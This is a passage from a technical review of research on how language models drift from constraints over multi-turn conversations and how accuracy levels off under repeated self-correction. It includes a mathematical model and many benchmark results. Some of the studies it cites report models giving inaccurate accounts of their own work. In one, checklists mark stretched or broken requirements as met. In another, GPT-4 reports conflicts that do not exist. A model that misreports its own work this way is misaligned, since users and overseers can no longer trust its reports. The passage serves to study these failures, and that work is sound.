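Simple arithmetic gives a similar decline. DRIFT-BENCH adds about 1.7 constraints per turn on average. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every constraint has a 95% chance of holding in the answer, however many others there are, and that failures are independent. The chance that all of them hold is then

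- at turn one: 0.95^1.7 ≈ 92%
- at turn ten: 0.95^17 ≈ 42%

The 95% was chosen to fit gpt-oss-120b, so the close match does not test the idea. A slightly stricter test assumes that each turn multiplies accuracy by the model's turn-one accuracy. This predicts turn-ten accuracies of 0.93^10 ≈ 48% for gpt-oss-120b and 0.72^10 ≈ 4% for Qwen3-8B. The actual figures were 40% and 6%.

A fixed chance of error per constraint is enough to produce a decline of roughly this size, but Kawada interprets the steepness as a sign that each new constraint does more than add that fixed chance. He expects that larger models alone will not solve the problem and that systems will need new ways to manage the constraints, and he may be right about the systems. The comparison is rough because conversations had between four and ten turns, so only the longest ones contribute to the figure for turn ten.

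Other experiments suggest that the chance of keeping each constraint falls as more are added. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models a writing task with up to ten instructions in a single prompt. They predicted how often a model would follow all of them by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. When those rates were measured one instruction at a time, the prediction was off by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions and 34 for ten. The average errors fell to 4 and 2 points when the rates were measured with the other instructions present.

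Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions therefore predicts how often a model follows all of them, but only if one uses the lower rates measured when the model is given several instructions at once. In a similar test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

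Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested fifteen more recent models on writing short texts under one to twelve constraints and found the same pattern. On average, a model met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each further constraint multiplied the success rate per constraint by about 0.92. With eight constraints, models met each one 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. If success on each constraint were independent, a 41% rate would mean meeting all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The real figure is higher partly because the average combines strong and weak models. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all of its constraints less than half the time once there were seven.

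Vasileva also measured whether failing one constraint made failing another more likely. The link was usually weak, except when two constraints depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. The link may be stronger in puzzles. For example, if Bob takes Ana's seat, Ana has to move as well, and each of them may have several constraints on who sits nearby.

### Whether the model has forgotten

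An answer can count as drift without breaking an old constraint, although Kawada describes drift as forgetting. Qwen3-8B got 28% of its answers wrong at turn one, when there was nothing earlier to forget. In a seating conversation that Kawada reproduces, the same model, answering directly, put Charlie next to Frank at turn two, when the user had just told it not to. At turn four it put Karen in seat 4, although the user had assigned her to seat 3 at turn one. The turn-four error could be due to forgetting.

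*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models and found that old constraints were no more likely to fail than recent ones. The researchers spread one to three formatting constraints over conversations of four to ten turns, and a program checked the final reply. With three constraints, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one. Conversation length made no detectable difference. Every task was solvable, because the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

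A model can also repeat a constraint correctly while breaking it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) describes a separate test, also called DriftBench, in which seven models wrote research proposals from a brief with fixed requirements. Over six turns, a simulated user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, the software asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation. These restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under this pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

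The brief stayed in the context throughout, so the restatements show that the models could still find the requirements, not that they had memorised them. The models also had to finish with a checklist of the requirements. Across five commercial models, Kruthof found 229 cases in which the checklist included a requirement that the proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and never flagged a problem.

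How often this happened depended heavily on which model judged the proposals. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of proposals that did not fully follow the brief, despite an accurate restatement, ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Claude identified, the model had stretched a requirement rather than plainly broken it. Having the model review the brief during the conversation helped some models but not others, much as the unchecked ledger did in Kawada's experiment. It lowered Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but left Llama's almost unchanged at 92.1%.

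*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different test. Models reproduced earlier instructions well but had trouble combining several related ones.

Conversations can also go wrong for reasons other than the number of constraints. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that accuracy across eight models fell by 36.3 points when users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. Adding a clarification that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy dropped noticeably at turns that introduced new constraints, but it also declined slowly when the model had only one constraint to follow throughout. In *SWE-IF* (2025), however, models editing code followed instructions better over several turns than in a single prompt,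 perhaps because they could make one targeted change at a time.

### Retries within a turn

The decline from turn one to turn ten is weak evidence about the effect of asking again, because the user adds constraints at every turn. In Kawada's experiment, the constraints stay the same only when a request is retried within a turn. The claim that accuracy soon levels off under repeated prompting applies to such retries. Accuracy across turns in DRIFT-BENCH does not level off in this way.

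The retries rarely fixed drift. On turns where the answer conflicted with the ledger, Qwen3-8B ended with a right answer 4.0% of the time, Qwen3-32B 5.5%, gpt-oss-120b 21.2% and gpt-oss-20b 33.3%. The two Qwen models did much better when the problem was an incomplete answer, such as a schedule missing an event, with right answers at the end of 65.5% and 69.8% of those turns.

Most of Qwen3-8B's conflicts remained after both retries. The alert occurred 12,089 times on 4,131 turns, an average of about 2.9 per turn out of a possible three (one for the first answer and one for each retry). For gpt-oss-20b the average was 2.2.

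The vague repair message may be part of the reason. Kawada proposes testing the answer against each ledger constraint separately and listing the ones it breaks, but has not tried this. In the example with the three talks, the model could then be told that the schedule has Bob on Tuesday, which the user ruled out at turn one. This would help only if the ledger were correct, and in that case Z3 could also find a valid schedule without asking the model again.

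Vasileva tested retries on texts with a fixed set of constraints. In one condition, the model reviewed and revised its own text once. In another, it wrote five separate versions and succeeded if any of them met every constraint. Each approach let models handle only one or two more constraints before their success rate fell below half. Asking the model to plan before writing made no difference.

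## Why accuracy levels off over repeated rounds

When a model reconsiders its answers to a fixed set of questions, some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that these opposing changes would make accuracy level off even if the model corrected errors as well in the tenth round as in the first.

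Their model needs two numbers. The retention rate, c, is the probability that a right answer is still right after one more round. The correction rate, r, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. (*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which introduced both measures, calls them the confidence level and the critique score.) If A is the current accuracy, then

next accuracy = c × A + r × (1 − A)

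Another round helps when the wrong answers it corrects outnumber the right answers it loses:

r × (1 − A) > (1 − c) × A

Suppose that in each round a model keeps a right answer with probability c = 0.95 and corrects a wrong one with probability r = 0.10, and that there are 1,000 questions. If the model starts with 500 right answers, it loses 25 and corrects 50 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to 52.5%. If it starts with 800 right answers, it loses 40 and corrects only 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The same rates lower accuracy in the second case because the model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

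Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong over one round of self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B, tested on the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, while the larger model's fell 1.1 points from 89.3%, because a much larger share of the smaller model's answers were wrong to begin with.

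### Where accuracy settles

Accuracy stops changing when gains and losses are equal. If L is the accuracy at which this happens, then

L = c × L + r × (1 − L), which gives L = r / (1 − c + r)

If a right answer stays right with probability c = 0.95 and a wrong answer is corrected with probability r = 0.10, accuracy levels off at 0.10 / 0.15, or 66.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, about 33 of the 667 right answers then become wrong each round, and about 33 of the 333 wrong answers become right, so accuracy can stay flat while individual answers keep changing.

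Subtracting L from both sides of the original equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

next accuracy − L = (c − r) × (A − L)

The distance to the limit shrinks by the same factor every round, so after t rounds

Aₜ = L + (c − r)ᵗ × (A₀ − L)

In the example, c − r is 0.85, so each round closes 15% of the remaining gap between accuracy and its limit. Starting from 50%, accuracy rises to 52.5%, 54.6%, 56.4%, 58.0% and 59.3%. The first round adds 2.5 points and the fifth adds 1.3, although neither rate has changed. Starting from 80%, accuracy falls towards the same limit and reaches 72.6% after five rounds.

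Accuracy can also level off quickly because a model often changes its answers. With c = 0.80 and r = 0.40, the limit is again 66.7%, but accuracy that starts at 50% reaches 65.6% after three rounds. At the limit, this model loses 133 right answers per round instead of 33.

Accuracy approaches its limit smoothly only if c is larger than r, meaning the model is more likely to be right after seeing a right answer than after seeing a wrong one. Yang and colleagues report that this holds in practice. A model that reversed every answer to a set of yes/no questions would not meet this condition, and its accuracy would swing from 80% to 20% and back.

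The limit L, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only when accuracy starts below L. When they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about its GSM8K answers, its accuracy started above L and fell towards it. The rates depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a prompt that makes the model abandon more right answers lowers L.

### Contradictory answers as a third state

This formula treats all wrong answers alike. Separating the contradictory ones from the rest shows how contradictions can almost disappear while accuracy stalls.

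Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a model's answers contradict themselves, 20% are consistent but wrong, and 50% are right. In each round, 30% of the contradictory answers become right and another 30% become consistent but wrong. In the same round, 6% of the consistent but wrong answers become right, and 4% of the right answers become consistent but wrong. No consistent answer, right or wrong, becomes contradictory.

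| Round | Contradictory (%) | Consistent but wrong (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 29.8 | 58.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33.9 | 61.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 35.8 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Limit | 0.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

In the first round, repaired contradictions add 9 points to accuracy, corrections of consistent errors add 1.2, and losses subtract 2. By the fourth round, few contradictions remain to repair, which leaves the simpler process with c = 0.96 and r = 0.06, whose limit is 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. Accuracy is already above that level, so it slowly falls. Meanwhile, contradictions have dropped by 97% and the share of consistent but wrong answers has nearly doubled.

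Better repairs would raise the peak but not the final level. If four out of five repaired answers, rather than half, became right, accuracy would peak at 69.5% in the third round and then fall towards the same 60%.

The example also shows how a forecast based on one round can be wrong. Across both kinds of wrong answer, the model corrects 20.4% in the first round but only 7.2% in the fourth. With the first figure, the two-rate formula gives a predicted limit of 83.6%.

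Formatting errors can have a similar effect. A grading program usually marks an answer it can't read as wrong, so when the model gives the same answer again in a readable format, it looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that such changes account for most of the apparent self-correction in models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Each answer needs this repair only once, so an estimate of r from the first round can be too high for later rounds. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain may have come from such formatting fixes.

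### How well the formula predicts real runs

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge. They estimated the starting accuracy, c and r from a single round of self-correction, then compared the predicted curve with the actual accuracy over five rounds. The prompt for each round repeated the question and showed only the latest answer. The predicted and actual curves were close.

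The researchers show results for only 22 of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets, because running every combination would have been expensive. These cover two models on all eight datasets and all eight models on BoolQ. The researchers compared the curves by eye and give no average error. Rates measured over the first round reproduce that round's result by simple arithmetic, so the evidence comes from the four rounds after it.

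The formula for the final accuracy, L, doesn't include the starting accuracy, so L shouldn't depend on it. In a separate and more convincing experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Its accuracy converged to the same level each time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit in *MarkovScale* and measure the prediction error. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five maths benchmarks, the predicted limits were off by 2.88 points on average. The error was at most 0.1 point on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two. They also seem to have taken their rates from runs of many rounds, which makes a close match easier because gains and losses balance once accuracy has settled, whatever the reason it settled.

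The forecasts assume that c and r stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama3-8B and found both rates nearly constant. In *RefineBench*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), the rates for DeepSeek-R1 changed sharply. Between the first and second turns, the model kept 94% of its right answers and corrected 2.6% of its wrong ones. Between the second and third, it kept only 57% and corrected 14.5%. At the first pair of rates, accuracy would have fallen from 44% to 43% at the third turn, but it fell to 33%. The tests also differ in that *RefineBench* let the model choose to stop revising, while Yang's loop did not.

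### Questions of unequal difficulty

The correction rate can fall even if the model's chance of fixing a wrong answer to each question never changes. Suppose half the questions are easy, with c = 0.95 and r = 0.45, and half are hard, with c = 0.80 and r = 0.05. The model starts with 70% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones. Across both groups, it keeps 90.5% of its right answers in the first round and corrects 17% of its wrong ones. The table compares the forecast from these pooled rates with what happens.

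| Round | Forecast from pooled rates (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Limit | 64.2 | 55.0 |

The forecast is too high because the model fixes the easy questions first. Hard questions then make up a growing share of the remaining wrong answers, so the overall correction rate drops from 17% to 9.4%. Accuracy actually levels off at the average of the two groups' limits, which are 90% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones.

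Code-writing experiments show this kind of decline. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), a program tested a model's code and sent back the errors, up to five times. The share of remaining problems that the model solved fell roughly exponentially with each attempt. The paper attributes this to fewer tractable problems being left. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, used the same measure on eighteen models and found that most lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

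A stronger model may have a lower correction rate, r, than a weaker one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models avoid the shallow mistakes that are easy to fix, so their remaining errors are harder to correct. If so, r depends on which errors are left as well as on the model's skill at revision, and a rate measured on one set of questions may not apply to another.

### When earlier attempts stay in view

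When a chat sends the model the whole history, the next answer can depend on every earlier attempt. A model that has given the same wrong answer three times may be less likely to change it than one that has given it once. A single value of r can't describe both cases, so accuracy may not approach the limit calculated from the first round.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how mistakes left in the context affect later steps, using a long task in which the model needed only recent information. The model performed significantly better when it saw fewer of its past turns.

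The conversation history also seems to explain part of the decline in debugging. Adnan and Kuhn gave models six attempts at each programming problem, and in one version of the test they cleared the conversation partway through and showed only the original problem. This raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's final accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.6% to 82.3%. Because starting afresh helped, the difficulty of the remaining problems can't fully explain the decline.

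However, a fresh start removes the latest failed program as well as the older ones, and the latest one alone may cause trouble. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models often wrote a nearly identical program after seeing their failed one. Having the model reflect on the failure reduced the copying, but sampling new programs without showing the old one worked at least as well and used far fewer tokens. Showing the model only its last answer satisfies the theory's assumption about history but may still keep r low.

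A history can also help, for example if it contains test results that rule out certain answers.

### Why a perfect checker removes the ceiling

Accuracy has a ceiling in this theory because the model keeps losing right answers. A perfect external checker prevents this. Once it recognises a right answer, the software stops asking and keeps that answer, so c is 1. The limit becomes

L = r / (1 − 1 + r) = r / r = 1

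This holds only if r is above zero. If r is zero, the model never corrects anything, and accuracy stays where it started. Otherwise, each round removes a share r of the remaining errors:

Aₜ = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ × (1 − A₀)

If r = 0.10 and accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 55% after one round and 67.2% after four, which is above the old limit of 66.7%. It reaches 82.6% after ten rounds and 99% after 38.

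Protecting right answers, even imperfectly, can raise the accuracy limit more than correcting wrong answers more often. If the chance of keeping a right answer (c) stays at 0.95, doubling the chance of correcting a wrong one (r) from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the limit from 66.7% to 80%. Raising c to 0.99 while r stays at 0.10 raises it to 90.9%.

Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect checker for Llama3-8B by using the reference answers to stop the model at its first correct answer. Accuracy followed the new formula and rose past the limit for ordinary self-correction. *Instruct-of-Reflection* (2025) ran a similar simulation with GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose steadily over the rounds, but it could not have fallen because the scoring ignored any change from right to wrong. Without the reference answers, accuracy was unstable and sometimes dropped, even when the model received tool feedback.

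Accuracy again has a ceiling if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Suppose each retry has a 10% chance of producing a right answer, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Each retry then has a 10% chance of ending the process with a right answer and a 4.5% chance (5% of the remaining 90%) of ending it with a wrong one. However many retries are allowed, only 69% (10 / 14.5) of the answers accepted on retries will be right.

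A checker also can't help much if the model rarely finds a right answer. In Kawada's experiment, Qwen3-8B corrected 4% of its wrong answers over two retries, or roughly 2% per retry. Even if that rate held steady, half of the wrong answers would still be wrong after 34 retries.

Differences in difficulty between problems slow progress further. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied repeated independent attempts at the same problems. For each problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. But the average of this chance over all problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, if enough problems have a success rate close to zero. Accuracy still approaches 100% then, although the curve may look flat for a long time.

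If the correction rate r keeps shrinking, some wrong answers may never be corrected, even with a perfect checker. Suppose r is 30% on the first retry and halves on each one after that. Although r never reaches zero, about 51% of the initially wrong answers stay wrong no matter how many retries are allowed. The coding experiments stopped after about five retries, too few to tell whether their correction rates would keep shrinking this fast.

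## What experiments on repeated prompting found

Another round of prompting raises accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it replaces right answers with wrong ones. Since 2023, researchers have tried to change that balance by rewording the request, showing the model different information and choosing different tasks.

### Early gains

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses the loop described earlier, with the same model writing the answer, the feedback and the revision. In one example, the model's reply to someone interested in table tennis contains no information about the game. The model points this out in its feedback, then writes a more engaging reply. According to Javaji and colleagues, the method's reported gains ranged from 5 to 40 percentage points across tasks.

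Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced one of these gains to a poor first prompt. The task was to write text that uses every concept on a list. *Self-Refine* had reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0%, and Huang and colleagues, using the same prompts, got a smaller rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

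Other early studies had used the correct answers to end the loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran self-correction with and without this help, for at most two rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Test | First answer | Stopped when right | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
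| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains with help are weak evidence of better reasoning. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two blind guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those errors and bring accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached with help.

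Without help, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on the same test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another one. The wording of the request also mattered. One round of review lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify its answer and explain. After a second round, accuracy was 36.5% with the first prompt and 41.5% with the second.

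### What "Are you sure?" does

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, tested GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One question asked how Canada came to be part of the UK. The model correctly chose the option that Canada is independent. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and chose "Canada is part of the United Kingdom." Across the test, asking this once cut accuracy from about 70% to about 45%, and accuracy stayed near that level for the rest of the ten rounds.

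Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology, and the researchers suspected that apologising led the model to change its answer. When they repeated the original question instead, apologies fell to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose over the rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%. Repeating the question and also asking for relevant facts eliminated the apologies, but accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 68.7% to 73.7%, so apologies can't be the whole explanation.

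Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found similar losses in newer models. They asked nine models the yes/no questions in BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model, by as little as 1.6 points for DeepSeek-R1 and as much as 20.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which changed 58.8% of its correct answers. When the researchers kept asking for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

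To see why, Zhang and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of Llama models, which shows the answer a model favours at each stage of its computation. The favoured answer switched more often after the follow-up than during the first attempt. In Llama-3-8B, the pattern after "Are you sure?" was very similar to the pattern after "You are wrong," which suggests that the model processed a neutral question much as it would a denial.

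The researchers also deleted parts of the conversation one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the probability of the final answer. When a model had abandoned a right answer, the follow-up request usually had the most influence. When it had kept a right answer, the original question had more influence. In these cases, the model's first answer was never the most influential part, even though the final answer was the same. This suggests that the model was answering the question again rather than relying on its earlier answer.

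If the follow-up distracts from the question, putting the question after it should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models:

| Model | First answer (%) | After "Are you sure?" (%) | With the question repeated at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6 | 62.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Repeating the question recovered most of the loss for GPT-4o, but only about 40% of it for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Llama. All three models still did worse than they would have if asked only once.

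The question was already in the conversation, so repeating it helped by placing it near the end, not by adding information. Krishna and colleagues found a gain, not just a smaller loss, when they repeated the question without "Are you sure?". The two experiments used different tests, but together they suggest that a follow-up should restate the task without hinting that the answer is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten conversations in which the model kept a right answer after the follow-up. On BoolQ, the fine-tuned model no longer abandoned any right answers, and a second attempt raised its accuracy by 4.1 points. The examples contained almost no new knowledge, so the earlier losses must have come largely from how the model responded to the follow-up.

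On tasks with many steps, a model that succeeds on its first attempt can fail on the second because it tries to improve its approach. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-4o had to put two pillows on a sofa and first succeeded by carrying them one at a time. On the second attempt, it tried to save time by picking up both at once, which the game does not allow. Its overall success rate in the game fell from 35.1% to 14.2%.

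### Twelve turns without the original task

Most of these experiments lasted only a few rounds. Javaji and colleagues ran twelve-turn conversations with four models: GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding problems and 50 hard maths problems. As in the last-answer loop described earlier, the prompt contained only the model's previous output and a request to change it.

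Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", "make it better" or "refine it". Others were specific to the task, asking for more novelty or practicality in ideas, more speed or readability in code, and more detail or a different method in maths. The paper gives two versions of the vague wording, one that begins by saying the work "can be better" and one that begins by saying it "is good". This difference could matter because models react strongly to a hint of doubt.

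When Claude was repeatedly asked for more novel ideas, it first proposed swarms of small sensors that follow ocean currents, then "cyborg plankton" at turn two. By turn ten it was describing the ocean as deleted browser history. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 by turn three and lowered the feasibility score from 5 to 1, and neither score changed after that. When Claude was asked for more practical ideas instead, they scored nearly perfectly on feasibility by turn eight.

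The first prompt asked for original, feasible ideas in no more than 200 words. Later prompts left out these requirements. Under the novelty request, Llama's final answers were more than sixteen times as long as its first ones but contained hardly any new phrases.

On coding problems, the stronger models did best on their first attempt. When the prompts asked for speed, Claude passed the tests on 90% of problems at turn one. By turn four, the pass rates of Claude and GPT-OSS-20B had often fallen to nearly zero. When the prompts were vague, Claude's programs grew to more than forty times their original length.

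Javaji and colleagues attribute this decline to over-engineering. But the tests measured whether the code solved the original problem, which the model could no longer see. Some first prompts also included existing code that the solution had to fit, so a later version might work on its own and still fail the tests because it no longer fitted that code. Repeating the task at every turn would have shown how much of the decline happened because the model couldn't see it.

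The decline did not occur in every conversation either. In one conversation about drawing a chart, Llama passed the tests at ten of the twelve turns. It failed at turn five because the program called a function that did not exist, and at turn six because the program contained an unclosed string. It passed every later turn, although the judge rated the code as needlessly complicated.

The later turns seemed to help most in maths. Averaged over all the requests, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the twelve turns and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail on each step worked best, bringing Llama to about 82% by the end, compared with 34% for "improve it" and 44% for "make it better". Asking for a different method left it at 22% or less. A detailed solution may restate more of the problem, which would make up for the problem being missing from the prompt, but the researchers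 did not test this.

Llama's 82% is hard to trust because the model is small and the problems were at olympiad level. A Gemini model graded all twelve attempts in a single request that included the reference solution. It gave Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10 at the last turn, even though it marked many of the answers correct. The experiment also didn't compare repeated prompting with twelve fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from having more chances to find the answer.

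Late turns did not always help. In one maths conversation, the model answered 15 at turn two, gave the right answer, 14, from turn three to turn six, and went back to 15 from turn seven to the end. A user who stopped at turn five would have had the right answer, but could not have known from the conversation to stop there.

### Finding an error and fixing it

An external checker can tell the software when to stop. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, measured how much this matters, and whether it helps to tell the model what is wrong. They used graph colouring, in which every point in a network needs a colour and linked points must have different ones. A timetable poses the same problem if the points are events, the colours are time slots and the links join events that can't overlap. GPT-4 tried 100 small networks, with up to 15 retries for each:

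| Method | Networks coloured correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 |
| Retries with GPT-4's own critique | 1 |
| Retries with a perfect checker | About 40 |
| 15 separate attempts, with a checker choosing | 40 |

Self-critique did so badly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs but never judged any of them correct. In 39 runs it reported a conflict that did not exist, for example between two points that were not linked, and requested another attempt. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

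The perfect checker prevented this, but the level of detail in its feedback made almost no difference. GPT-4 did about as well when told only that the colouring was wrong as when it received a list of every conflict. It did equally well with 15 separate attempts and no feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* extends the experiment to the Game of 24 and planning problems. There too, GPT-4 kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback when it was sent only the original prompt again until a checker accepted its answer.

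Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the 1,000 problems of their benchmark, RefineBench, which include essays, law exam questions and maths. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The researchers varied how much of the checklist the model saw when it revised. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed:

| What the model saw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
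|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Turn five, no checklist | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| Turn five, the whole checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| Turn five, the criteria it had failed | 94.7 | 69.7 |

Giving Gemini the whole checklist, without saying which criteria it had missed, raised its result at turn five by 44.5 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix problems they can't find. When the feedback covered only half of the criteria, the models fixed most of the failures in that half but had trouble with the rest.

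A checklist can also contain part of the answer. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then revised them. If a criterion is that an essay mentions a particular legal rule, the model can learn from the checklist which rule to mention. Most of Gemini's improvement came at turn two, when it first received the checklist and its pass rate rose to 70.7%. It might have done nearly as well with the checklist in the first prompt and no revision, as in the concept-list task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

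This also explains why feedback mattered much more here than in graph colouring. The RefineBench checklist told models what the graders were looking for. In graph colouring, GPT-4 already had all the links and the rule about colours, so it could have worked out the list of conflicts itself. Its difficulty was finding a colouring that satisfied everything at once. Kawada's satisfiable drift is closer to graph colouring because the constraints are already in the ledger, so naming the broken one may help less than the RefineBench results suggest.

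The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains of thought that were 69.7% shorter after its first answer. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem in the first turn, but by the third it mainly confirmed that its existing solution was consistent and complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when the researchers let it reason for longer, but it still improved only slightly from one turn to the next.

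### Tasks where self-correction works

Self-correction raises accuracy on some tasks without outside help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models the question again along with its own earlier answer. The largest gains were on SAT, a type of logic puzzle where the goal is to find true or false values that make a formula true. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula.

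| Model | SAT, first answer (%) | SAT, revised (%) | HLE, first answer (%) | HLE, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

HLE, short for Humanity's Last Exam, is a set of expert-level questions, limited here to multiple choice. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of just over one percentage point. On SAT, none of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

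Stav and colleagues argue that self-correction helps most when a model can check its own answer. To test this, they had two language models rate the subtasks of another benchmark, BBEH, on how easily their answers could be verified and how much reasoning they required. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from self-correction (0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning). On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, revision usually made little difference or made answers worse.

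The graph-colouring result shows that self-checking can fail even when the check is easy. Checking a colouring is as simple as checking a SAT answer, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when it judged its own work. The newer models may be better at such checks, but they also revised only once, while GPT-4 went through up to 15 rounds of mostly false criticism. Running the newer models through the longer loop would show which difference mattered more.

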